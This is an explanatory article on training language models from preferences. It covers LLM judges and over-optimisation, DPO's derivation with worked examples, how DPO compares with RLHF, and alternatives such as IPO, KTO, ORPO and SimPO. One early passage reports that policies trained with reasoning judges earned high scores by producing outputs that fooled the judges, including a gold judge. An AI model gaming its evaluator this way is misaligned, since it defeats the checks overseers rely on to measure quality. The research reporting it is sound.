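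The runs with non-reasoning judges over-optimised in the usual way. The training judge's scores climbed towards 9, while the gold judge's scores rose and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the decline, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty.

Both sets of scores kept rising when policies were trained with the 4B and 8B judges that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning. The gold scores rose slowly for roughly 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster. A 1.7B reasoning judge was too weak to sustain the improvement. Policies trained with it eventually got worse, though less so than those trained with a 1.7B judge without reasoning.

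The amount of reasoning also mattered. The researchers trained three versions of the 8B judge, which averaged about 43, 200 and 982 tokens of reasoning and reached agreement scores of 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3. Over-optimisation was worst with the shortest reasoning. The middle version trained better policies, but on average they were worse than those from the longest. Much of the benefit therefore seems to depend on the long reasoning that makes judges expensive to run.

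However, the policies trained on reasoning judges scored high by producing outputs that fooled judges, including the gold judge and GPT-4.1 on a separate benchmark. Their gold scores therefore don't show that they gave better answers. The reasoning judges had learned from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, so they probably shared its weaknesses, and a policy that exploited one judge could also exploit the other. With the judges that didn't reason, the gold score fell, which at least showed that something was wrong.

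The experiment shows that a reasoning judge can be a closer substitute for the model that taught it, but not that it is a better substitute for people. It also weakens the case that developers can quickly repair judges. Liu and colleagues changed the gold judge's prompt several times to address the problem, but the judge still failed to recognise it. A developer would need some people to read the responses during training, whichever scorer supplies the reward.

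Comparing responses in pairs didn't solve the problem either. An 8B reasoning judge chose the same winner as the gold judge 94.8% of the time, compared with 90.0% for a judge that didn't reason. The policies trained with these judges showed the same contrast as before, and training took about six times as long as with single scores.

### What do the remedies cost?

Reducing the number of ties can be almost free. Liu and colleagues didn't use the single whole number that the judge gave each response. They used its expected score,

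$$s = \sum_{k=0}^{9} k\,p(k),$$

where $p(k)$ is the probability that the judge assigns to score $k$. If one response has a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, its reward is 7.4. Another with a 90% chance of a 7 and a 10% chance of an 8 gets 7.1. The most likely score is 7 in both cases, but the policy can now learn from the difference. The method requires access to the judge's token probabilities, which Norman and colleagues found that most of the providers they tested don't offer.

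An LLM judge can be shown each pair of responses in both orders, which doubles the cost. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends recording a tie if the verdict changes with the order. This prevents an arbitrary winner from influencing the policy, but it produces more ties.

Averaging repeated verdicts reduces random noise but multiplies the cost. Yagubyan found that a majority vote needed 11 verdicts, on average, to have a 95% chance of matching the result of all 50. In the earlier example, where GPT-5 mini compares every pair in each group, 11 verdicts per pair would raise the cost of the judge's output from about $5,700 to $63,000.

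Collecting many votes per pair is probably poor value for training. The pairs that need the most votes are often the ones where the answers are almost equally good, so choosing the wrong winner does little harm. Training also averages over thousands of prompts, which reduces the effect of random errors even if the judge grades each response once. The same money could pay for more rollouts. Averaging also doesn't correct a consistent bias, so eleven verdicts from Qwen 3 8B with the answers in the same order would mostly repeat the same preference.

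Using several different judges can help with biases they don't share. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested judges that check whether sources support a claim. It recommends either combining judges that disagree or selecting ones that usually agree, and neither requires a stronger model. But agreement is only useful if the judges are right, and Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models all rewarded the same bad habits.

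Consistency training does more of the work before the judge is used. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge in three stages, using about 16,000 examples. The judge first learned to apply written rubrics. It then learned through DPO to prefer judgements unaffected by irrelevant changes, such as a different answer order, length or format. Finally, GRPO rewarded it when its scores for individual answers agreed with its choice between them.

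The 8B version's agreement with human labels on one benchmark rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. Its individual scores matched its pairwise choices 65.5% of the time, up from 60.6% for the model it started from, but they still conflicted in about a third of cases. These are benchmark results on existing answers, and the Meta–Yale experiment showed that such results can reveal little about a judge's effect on a policy.

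FairJudge can also skip its written reasoning. On one consumer GPU, the 8B version took almost 17 minutes to judge 1,000 examples with reasoning and 79 seconds without it. Yang and colleagues report only a small loss of accuracy. The extra speed is useful for evaluating finished models, but skipping the reasoning is riskier in training, since policies trained with non-reasoning judges over-optimised most clearly in the Meta–Yale study.

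Another option is to give the judge a good reference answer for each prompt. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* reports that answers from frontier models made weaker judges substantially more accurate, and that human-written answers also helped stronger judges. Policies trained with these judges performed about as well as those trained with fine-tuned reward models. A reference costs extra to produce, but the judge can reuse it for every response to the same prompt, so the earlier example run would need at most 102,400 references for its 819,200 responses.

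## How does DPO train on preferences without a reward model?

DPO starts from the same KL-penalised objective as RLHF but maximises it without reinforcement learning. The objective has an exact solution, in which a response's reward determines how much more likely the best policy is to produce it than the reference model is. Rafailov and colleagues inverted this relationship, so that the policy's own probabilities replace the reward.

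### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's responses, of the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. For a single prompt, RLHF therefore looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum, and the rules of logarithms combine the two terms:

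$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The bottom of the fraction is the reference model's probability for a response, multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. These products don't add up to 1 across all responses, so they aren't probabilities yet. Dividing each one by their total, $Z(x)$, gives a proper distribution:

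$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective is now the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z(x)$, which the policy can't affect. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses.

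| Response | Reward | Reference model | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 | Best policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60% | 28% | 7% | under 0.1% |
| B | 1 | 30% | 38% | 27% | under 0.1% |
| C | 2 | 10% | 34% | 66% | over 99.9% |

At β = 1, B remains more likely than C despite its lower reward. At β = 0.1, the best policy almost always chooses C.

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ this way for a real language model, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. According to Zeng and colleagues, Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, which allows more than $10^{510}$ different responses of 100 tokens.

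DPO gets around this by solving the formula for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The first term measures how much more likely the best policy is than the reference model to produce the response. The second term depends only on the prompt. In the example with β = 1, the best policy is 3.43 times as likely as the reference model to produce C, so the first term is the logarithm of 3.43, or 1.23. Adding the prompt term of 0.77 gives C's reward of 2. For B, the terms are 0.23 and 0.77, which add up to its reward of 1.

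The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the 0.77 is the same for both and cancels, leaving a difference of 1.23 − 0.23 = 1. The preference probability therefore doesn't depend on the sum that nobody can compute.

The last step replaces the unknown best policy $\pi^*$ with $\pi_\theta$, the policy in training, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the labels:

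$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)\big/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)\big) \;-\; \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

As before, $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected responses, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the preference pairs in the dataset. The loss is the same as for training a reward model, except that β times a log-probability ratio replaces each score. Because the responses are fixed texts, ordinary gradient descent works without having to differentiate through a sampling step.

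### A worked example

This example uses one preference pair and a β of 0.1. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so it is usually a large negative number. A 40-token response whose tokens each have a probability of about 35% has a log-probability of about −42.

| Response | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, policy | Change | Change × β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
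| Chosen | −42 | −40 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected | −44 | −45 | −1 | −0.1 |

The margin is 0.2 − (−0.1) = 0.3. The predicted probability that people prefer the chosen response is $\sigma(0.3)$, or 0.574, and the loss is $-\log 0.574$, or 0.554. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0, a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.693.

### Why do wrongly ordered pairs weigh more?

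Write $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ for $\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, the last column of the table, and $m$ for the margin, which is the chosen response's value minus the rejected one's. The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(-m)\,\nabla_\theta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}\right].$$

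Gradient descent moves the weights in the opposite direction, which makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ weights each pair by the probability that the policy currently assigns to the wrong label.

| Margin | Predicted preference for the chosen response | Loss | Weight in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | 3.049 | 0.953 |
| −0.3 | 42.6% | 0.854 | 0.574 |
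| 0 | 50.0% | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.3 | 57.4% | 0.554 | 0.426 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 0.049 | 0.047 |

A pair with a margin of −3 counts about 20 times as much as one with a margin of 3. The policy has already learned the second pair, so there is little reason to change its weights further.

The weighting also lets DPO learn how strong a preference is. Suppose many people label the same pair and 57.4% prefer the first response. At a margin of 0.3, the labels in its favour push the margin up with a strength of 0.574 × 0.426, and the labels against it push the margin down with a strength of 0.426 × 0.574, so the margin stays there. But most datasets label each pair only once, so no opposing labels hold the margin in place.

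Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising the chosen response's log-probability and lowering the rejected one's without DPO's weighting. The resulting model's summaries of Reddit posts soon broke down into repetitions of the word "when". They blamed the unlimited pressure to make rejected responses less likely. DPO reduces that pressure as the margin between the chosen and rejected responses grows. But it controls only the margin, so the chosen response can also become less likely during training.

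### What DPO removes and what it keeps

| Ingredient | RLHF with PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | Yes | Yes |
| Separate reward model | Yes | No |
| Value model | Yes | No |
| Sampling from the policy during training | Yes | No |
| Reference model | Yes | Yes, or its stored log-probabilities |
| A choice of β | Yes | Yes |

DPO needs the reference model only for the log-probabilities of responses already in the dataset, and these never change. In *Lecture 6* of his course, Lambert recommends computing them once and storing them, which takes two numbers per pair. The reference model then doesn't have to be in memory during training. PPO can't precompute them because every batch contains new responses.

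The derivation works best if the reference model resembles the model that generated the responses. When that model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use the result as both the reference model and the policy's starting point.

Developers still have to choose β. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. Some PPO runs adjust the strength of the KL penalty during training, whereas DPO optimises towards a solution determined by the dataset and the chosen β. If the policy moves too far from the reference model, the developer usually has to train again with a larger β, but can reuse the same labels.

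Most DPO projects still depend on a strong LLM judge to label the preference pairs. The developer pays for these labels once, before training, and the policy learns whatever biases they contain.

### The policy as an implicit reward model

Researchers call $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ the implicit reward. In the worked example, the chosen response has an implicit reward of 0.2 and the rejected one −0.1. The implicit reward is zero when the policy is exactly as likely as the reference model to produce the response, whereas a reward model's score has no natural zero.

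Rafailov and colleagues proved that this form doesn't restrict which preferences DPO can express, assuming the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. Reward functions that differ only by a prompt-dependent constant predict the same preferences and have the same best policy, and exactly one function in each such family has this form.

After training, a developer can use the implicit reward to score any response by running it through both the policy and the reference model. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that this reward is also a sum with one term per token. If the chosen response's log-probability rose by 2, the terms show which tokens account for the rise, even though the preference label applied only to the whole response.

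The implicit reward is often less accurate than an ordinary reward model, even when both start from the same language model and use the same data and loss. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, all trained on UltraFeedback. The implicit reward was less accurate than the ordinary reward model on paraphrased or translated test responses. On mathematics and code, which the training data didn't focus on, it was as accurate or more accurate.

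They trace the weakness to the implicit reward's dependence on exact wording. An ordinary reward model computes its score from an internal representation, which tends to be similar for "I apologise for the delay" and "Sorry this is late". The implicit reward depends on the probability of each particular token, so training that raises the reward for one of these sentences may leave the reward for the other unchanged or even lower it.

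Other researchers had suggested a different cause: a DPO-trained model must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this on a puzzle where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. The model had to tell whether a route through a network visited every point once and returned to the start. On new networks, the implicit reward picked the correct route 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the ordinary reward model (98.0%), even though the DPO-trained model generated no correct routes.

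The DPO loss depends on relative changes in probability. With β at 0.1, raising a correct answer's probability from one in a billion to 20 in a billion, while the wrong answers barely change, produces a margin of 0.3. The implicit reward now ranks the answers correctly, but the policy will still almost never write the right one. A developer who tracks only how often the implicit reward ranks pairs correctly therefore learns little about the quality of the policy's own responses.

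### The original experiments

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, using models that are small and old by current standards. The first task was to continue the opening words of a film review so that the review was positive. They used GPT-2-large (about 0.8 billion parameters) to generate four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. A sentiment classifier ranked the continuations, which gave six preference pairs per opening, or 150,000 in all.

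The classifier's score was also the true reward, so the researchers could measure exactly how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence. They did 22 training runs across the methods and settings and tested each policy every 100 steps. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores. Since PPO had the correct reward in those runs, its disadvantage must have come from the optimisation, not from an inaccurate reward model.

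The summarisation experiment started from a version of the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J already trained to summarise Reddit posts. People labelled the preferences, but a different, similarly trained model wrote the summaries in the pairs. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. The dialogue experiment used the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations, and GPT-4 compared the policy's replies with the chosen replies in the test set.

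| Test | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, wins against human-written ones | 61% | 57% |
| News summaries, wins against the reference summaries | 36% | 26% |
| Reddit summaries, head to head, human raters | 58% | 42% |
| Dialogue | Beat the chosen replies | No working PPO model |

The news test measured how the policies trained on Reddit handled a new kind of text without further training. The quality of DPO's summaries also depended less on the sampling temperature than PPO's did. At high temperatures, PPO's summaries could be as poor as those of the original GPT-J.

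The evidence is weaker for dialogue. Rafailov and colleagues tried a publicly available PPO model but couldn't find a prompt or temperature that made it beat the base Pythia model. They instead used best-of-128 sampling with a reward model as a rough substitute for PPO, and DPO did about as well or better with far less computation per reply.

Whether GPT-4 preferred DPO's or PPO's summaries depended on the prompt. With a simple prompt, it preferred DPO's 47% of the time. When the prompt also asked for concision, it preferred them 54% of the time, closer to the human raters' 58%, which is based on 272 responses. The researchers used the second prompt for the main results because it generally matched human judgements better.

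The experiments showed that DPO, a much simpler method, could compete with PPO, but they covered only a few PPO set-ups. DPO did less well in later comparisons with more carefully tuned PPO. Lambert recalls that developers didn't find data and settings that made DPO work well until the autumn of 2023, after which models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 prompted a lot of research on it.

### When does DPO give the same result as RLHF?

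DPO and RLHF reach the same policy if data is unlimited, optimisation is perfect, people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the preference pairs cover the possible responses well enough, and the policy is flexible enough to represent the best distribution. In practice, none of these conditions holds exactly.

The Bradley–Terry model can fail even if every labeller is perfectly consistent. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three people and three answers, A, B and C. From best to worst, one person ranks them C, A, B; another B, C, A; and the third A, B, C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. A separate reward model would have the same problem, so the limitation isn't specific to DPO.

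#### Responses that the data don't cover

DPO and RLHF can produce different policies when the preference dataset covers too few of the possible responses. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, proved that every policy RLHF can find also minimises the DPO loss, but that the DPO loss has other minimisers that RLHF excludes. Zeng and colleagues (2026) trace these extra solutions to the last step of the derivation. The formula for $\pi^*$ fixes the probability of every response, whereas the DPO loss only constrains the responses in the dataset.

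Their example, which comes from Xu and colleagues, has three possible answers and one preference label, in favour of answer 1 over answer 2.

| Answer | Reference model | RLHF | One policy that minimises the DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (chosen) | 50% | 100% | 10% |
| 2 (rejected) | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 (not in the data) | 0% | 0% | 90% |

The DPO loss here depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of answers 2 and 1. It is lowest whenever the policy never gives answer 2 and gives answer 1 some probability, however small. The rest of the probability can go to answer 3. Under RLHF, the policy can't give answer 3, because the reference model gives it zero probability, and zero times any reward factor is still zero.

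A real language model gives every response at least a tiny probability, so the contrast is less absolute than the table suggests. If the reference model gave answer 3 a probability of 0.1%, a reward model might mistakenly score it highly, and RLHF might then favour it too. But the KL penalty discourages such a large shift. With β at 0.1, giving answer 3 90% of the time raises the RLHF objective above that of always giving answer 1 only if the reward model scores answer 3 at least about 0.6 higher than answer 1. The DPO loss doesn't penalise the same shift.

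Xu and colleagues saw a milder version of this in a small test with eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one response that the data didn't cover from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some uncovered responses too highly, but the KL penalty helped PPO keep their probabilities low. Zeng and colleagues advise against using DPO when the preference data cover the possible answers poorly.

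#### Policies that can't represent the best distribution

The formula for $\pi^*$ assumes that the policy can give any probability to any response. A language model has far fewer weights than there are possible responses, so changing the probability of one response also changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) showed that DPO can therefore make a policy worse, even with unlimited preference data that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

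In their example, three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy initially gives each the same probability. The policy has only one adjustable number, which raises the first response's probability and lowers the second's, or the reverse. Nearly all the labels compare the first response with the third. The table shows the outcome with β set to 1, in the limit where the other comparisons don't influence DPO.

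| Policy | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Reward 1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| After DPO | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| After RLHF with an accurate reward model | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

DPO correctly learns that the first response is better than the third, but it can express this only by making the best response rarer. RLHF first learns all three rewards, which takes only a few comparisons of each kind if the data are plentiful overall, and then looks for the best available policy. The example is deliberately extreme, and a model with billions of weights is much more flexible, so the size of this effect in practice has to be measured. But the example does show that the mix of comparisons in the data can affect DPO's result when the policy is limited.

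A limited reward model causes the opposite problem. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2026) compared the methods by the true reward they achieve minus the KL penalty, again assuming unlimited data.

| | Reward model flexible enough | Reward model too limited |
|---|---|---|
| Policy flexible enough | Same result | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy too limited | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

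DPO trains the policy directly on the preference labels, which avoids the risk that a small reward model loses information the larger policy could have learned from them. InstructGPT, for example, used a 6B reward model to train a 175B policy.

With limited data, DPO and a method that trains a separate reward model can perform differently even if both models are flexible enough. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which the reward depends on only a few of many features. DPO's error shrinks no faster than $d/n$, where $d$ is the total number of features and $n$ is the number of labels. A separate reward model can reduce the error to roughly $k\log d/n$, where $k$ is the number of features that matter. If 10 features out of 10,000 matter, that is about 100 times smaller, ignoring constants. This advantage requires training the reward model to rely on few features, which ordinary reward-model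 training doesn't explicitly do.

#### Can the policy still prefer the rejected response?

Matching RLHF doesn't guarantee that the policy will be more likely to write the chosen response than the rejected one. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −44, and training changes these to −48 and −45. The margin is 0.3 and the loss is 0.554, as in the worked example, but the policy is still about 20 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one.

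*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two methods stop being equivalent when the reference model strongly favors the rejected response, but the paper's formula for the best RLHF policy suggests otherwise. If the chosen response starts 6 behind the rejected one in log-probability, the true difference in reward is 0.3, and β is 0.1, RLHF improves the chosen response's relative log-probability by 0.3/0.1 = 3, which leaves it 3 behind. With enough accurate Bradley–Terry data and a flexible policy, DPO reaches the same point. The chosen response remains less likely under both methods because the preference is too weak, at this β, to overcome the reference model's bias.

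Yang and colleagues also warn that the DPO gradient fades as the margin grows, which could stop the policy from improving before it favours the chosen response. The fading is modest in this example, because closing the whole gap of 6 takes a margin of 0.6, which lowers the pair's weight only from 0.5 to 0.35. Their broader warning still applies to both methods, since a poor reference model can leave the policy preferring bad responses even when training goes as intended. A smaller β or a better fine-tuned starting model would help, but a smaller β also lets the policy move further on every other pair.

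## Do the other offline methods improve on DPO?

DPO removes the separate reward model, but it still needs preference pairs, a reference model and usually a supervised fine-tuning stage first. Researchers have proposed dozens of other offline losses, many of which remove one of these requirements. That can be a good reason to use them, but there is little evidence that any of them reliably trains a better policy than well-tuned DPO.

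Some of these losses are easier to compare with DPO using one extra symbol. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the chosen response's log-probability since the start of training, minus the change in the rejected one's:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}.$$

The DPO loss for one pair is then $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. In the earlier example, the chosen response gained 2 and the rejected one lost 1, so $\Delta$ is 3.

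### IPO: a limit on the margin

With one label per pair, DPO keeps widening the margin even if the preference was slight. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) gives $\Delta$ a finite target instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

This loss pulls $\Delta$ towards $1/(2\tau)$ from either side. If $\tau$ is 0.1, the target is 5, and a pair with a $\Delta$ of 3 or 7 has a loss of 4. DPO would keep raising $\Delta$ in both cases.

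If many people label the same pair and 60% prefer the first response, the opposing labels lower the best value of $\Delta$ from 5 to 1. With one label per pair, $\Delta$ has the same target whether the preference is slight or strong. IPO also drops the Bradley–Terry assumption, but it still needs preference pairs and a reference model.

### KTO: single labels instead of pairs

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons produce labels on single responses, which DPO can't use directly. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a loss for this kind of data. They based it on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. With $r = \log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$, the loss for one response is

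$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,[1-\sigma(\beta(r - z_0))] & \text{if the response is good,}\\ \lambda_U\,[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r))] & \text{if it is bad.}\end{cases}$$

KTO raises the implicit rewards of good responses above a baseline $z_0$ and lowers those of bad ones below it. The baseline is an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. To avoid sampling new responses, KTO computes this estimate by pairing each prompt in a batch with another prompt's response, which takes an extra forward pass.

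The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ correct for unequal numbers of good and bad responses. If there are ten bad responses for every good one, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving each good response 10 to 15 times the weight of a bad one.

Unlike DPO, KTO also gives less weight to examples with very surprising labels. If a response labelled good has a $\beta(r-z_0)$ of −3, KTO gives it less than a fifth of the weight of a response at the baseline. DPO gives a pair with a margin of −3 almost twice the weight of a pair with a margin of 0. KTO is therefore less affected by wrong labels, but it may also fail to learn from examples that are difficult and correct. A lower $\beta$ and more passes over the data reduce this risk.

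In one test, the researchers trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written conversations, and compared its responses with the dataset's preferred ones. DPO won 60.0% of comparisons and KTO 65.2%. KTO still won 63.1% with only one response per prompt, which cut the training data by 72%. The margins of error were nearly four points either way, so the results are better evidence that KTO works without paired responses than that it beats DPO.

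### ORPO: one training stage

Supervised fine-tuning on chosen responses can make rejected ones more likely too, because the two often share a topic and style. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, saw this when they fine-tuned a small model only on the chosen responses from a dialogue dataset. Their method, odds ratio preference optimisation, adds a preference term to ordinary fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log p_c \;-\; \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_c/(1-p_c)}{p_r/(1-p_r)}\right).$$

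Here $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the geometric mean token probabilities in the chosen and rejected responses. The first term trains the policy to imitate the chosen response, and the second raises the odds of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. If $p_c$ is 0.5 and $p_r$ is 0.4, the odds are 1 and 0.67. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the first term is 0.69 and the second is only 0.05.

ORPO needs neither a reference model nor a separate fine-tuning stage. Hong and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 0.1 to 0.25 and reported much better chat results than fine-tuning followed by DPO. However, their DPO baseline was weak. On Llama-2 7B, it produced responses they couldn't evaluate. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) later found that ORPO worked better from a fine-tuned model than from a base model, so skipping the extra stage may lower quality.

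### SimPO: no reference model

DPO rewards a response for becoming more likely than it was under the reference model, but the finished policy generates text using only its own probabilities. Meng and colleagues found that in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ordered correctly, the chosen response had a lower average log-probability per token than the rejected one. Their method, simple preference optimisation (SimPO), trains on that average directly:

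$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. The loss makes the chosen response more likely per token than the rejected one, by a margin set by $\gamma$.

In the earlier DPO example, the chosen response had a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −45. If they contain 40 and 50 tokens, their average log-probabilities per token are −1.0 and −0.9. DPO ranks the pair correctly, with a margin of 0.3, but SimPO ranks the rejected response higher because its average is higher. With $\beta$ at 2 and $\gamma$ at 1, the value inside $\sigma$ is −1.2 and the SimPO loss is 1.46.

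Without dividing by length, SimPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9% in one set-up, and the policy wrote long, repetitive responses. Setting $\gamma$ to zero instead lowered the win rate to 16.8%.

SimPO took about 20% less time and used about 10% less memory than a standard implementation of DPO. Storing the reference model's log-probabilities in advance gives DPO the same memory saving.

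Dropping the reference model also removes the restraint on how far the policy moves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that SimPO can be less stable than DPO when training is aggressive. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse with well-tuned settings and a low learning rate, but acknowledge that the policy could in principle reach a low loss while its responses get worse.

Two ranking losses from around the same time as DPO had already done without a reference model:

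$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SLiC\text{-}HF}} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) + \log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big) - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RRHF}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{|y_r|} - \frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{|y_c|}\right) - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x).$$

SLiC-HF stops widening the gap once the chosen response's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by $\delta$, while RRHF stops as soon as the chosen response has the higher average log-probability per token. Both also train the model to imitate a good response, which SLiC-HF takes from the fine-tuning data or from the best of several samples ($y^*$). RRHF can rank more than two responses at once, but Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that it still needs a reward model to produce the ranking, even though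 it avoids reinforcement learning.

### Choosing between them

| Method | Data needed | Reference model | Settings | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preference pairs | Yes | β | Margins keep growing on pairs labelled once |
| IPO | Preference pairs | Yes | τ | Slight and strong preferences get the same target |
| KTO | Single responses labelled good or bad | Yes | β and two weights | Learns too little from difficult examples |
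| ORPO | Preference pairs | No | λ | Imitation outweighs the preference signal |
| SimPO | Preference pairs | No | β and γ | Nothing holds the policy near its starting point |

Meng and colleagues compared all these methods, tuning the settings of each. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B. "Base" is a version they fine-tuned, and "Instruct" is Meta's finished chat model. The chat scores are AlpacaEval 2 win rates adjusted for length, and the maths scores are accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

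| Method | Chat, Base | Chat, Instruct | Maths, Base | Maths, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.2% | 26.0% | 46.3% | 68.7% |
| DPO | 18.2% | 40.3% | 38.7% | 49.8% |
| IPO | 14.4% | 35.6% | 22.7% | 58.2% |
| KTO | 14.2% | 33.1% | 39.0% | 57.0% |
| ORPO | 12.2% | 28.5% | 50.0% | 64.6% |
| SimPO | 22.0% | 44.7% | 31.5% | 50.7% |

SimPO had the highest chat score here and in two further set-ups with Mistral-7B. IPO, KTO, ORPO and the two early ranking losses scored below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four set-ups. On maths, ORPO kept the most accuracy of the methods in the table, probably because it also trains the model to imitate good responses, while SimPO lost more accuracy than DPO with the Base model.

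The comparison may favour SimPO, because SimPO's developers ran it and tried 12 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for their method, compared with three values of $\beta$ for DPO. It may also understate KTO's performance, because the highest learning rate they tried was a fifth of the default that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO. When Ethayarajh and colleagues tested a different 7B model, KTO scored 53.5% on GSM8K, DPO 40.0% and ORPO 36.5%.

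### A comparison of 20 variants

Comparisons run by a method's own developers can be biased in this way. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared many methods using the same training system, models, optimiser and evaluation. The study took about 240 training runs and 235 GPU-hours, using Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The preference pairs came from the models' own answers to GSM8K's training problems, and supervised fine-tuning used the correct solutions.

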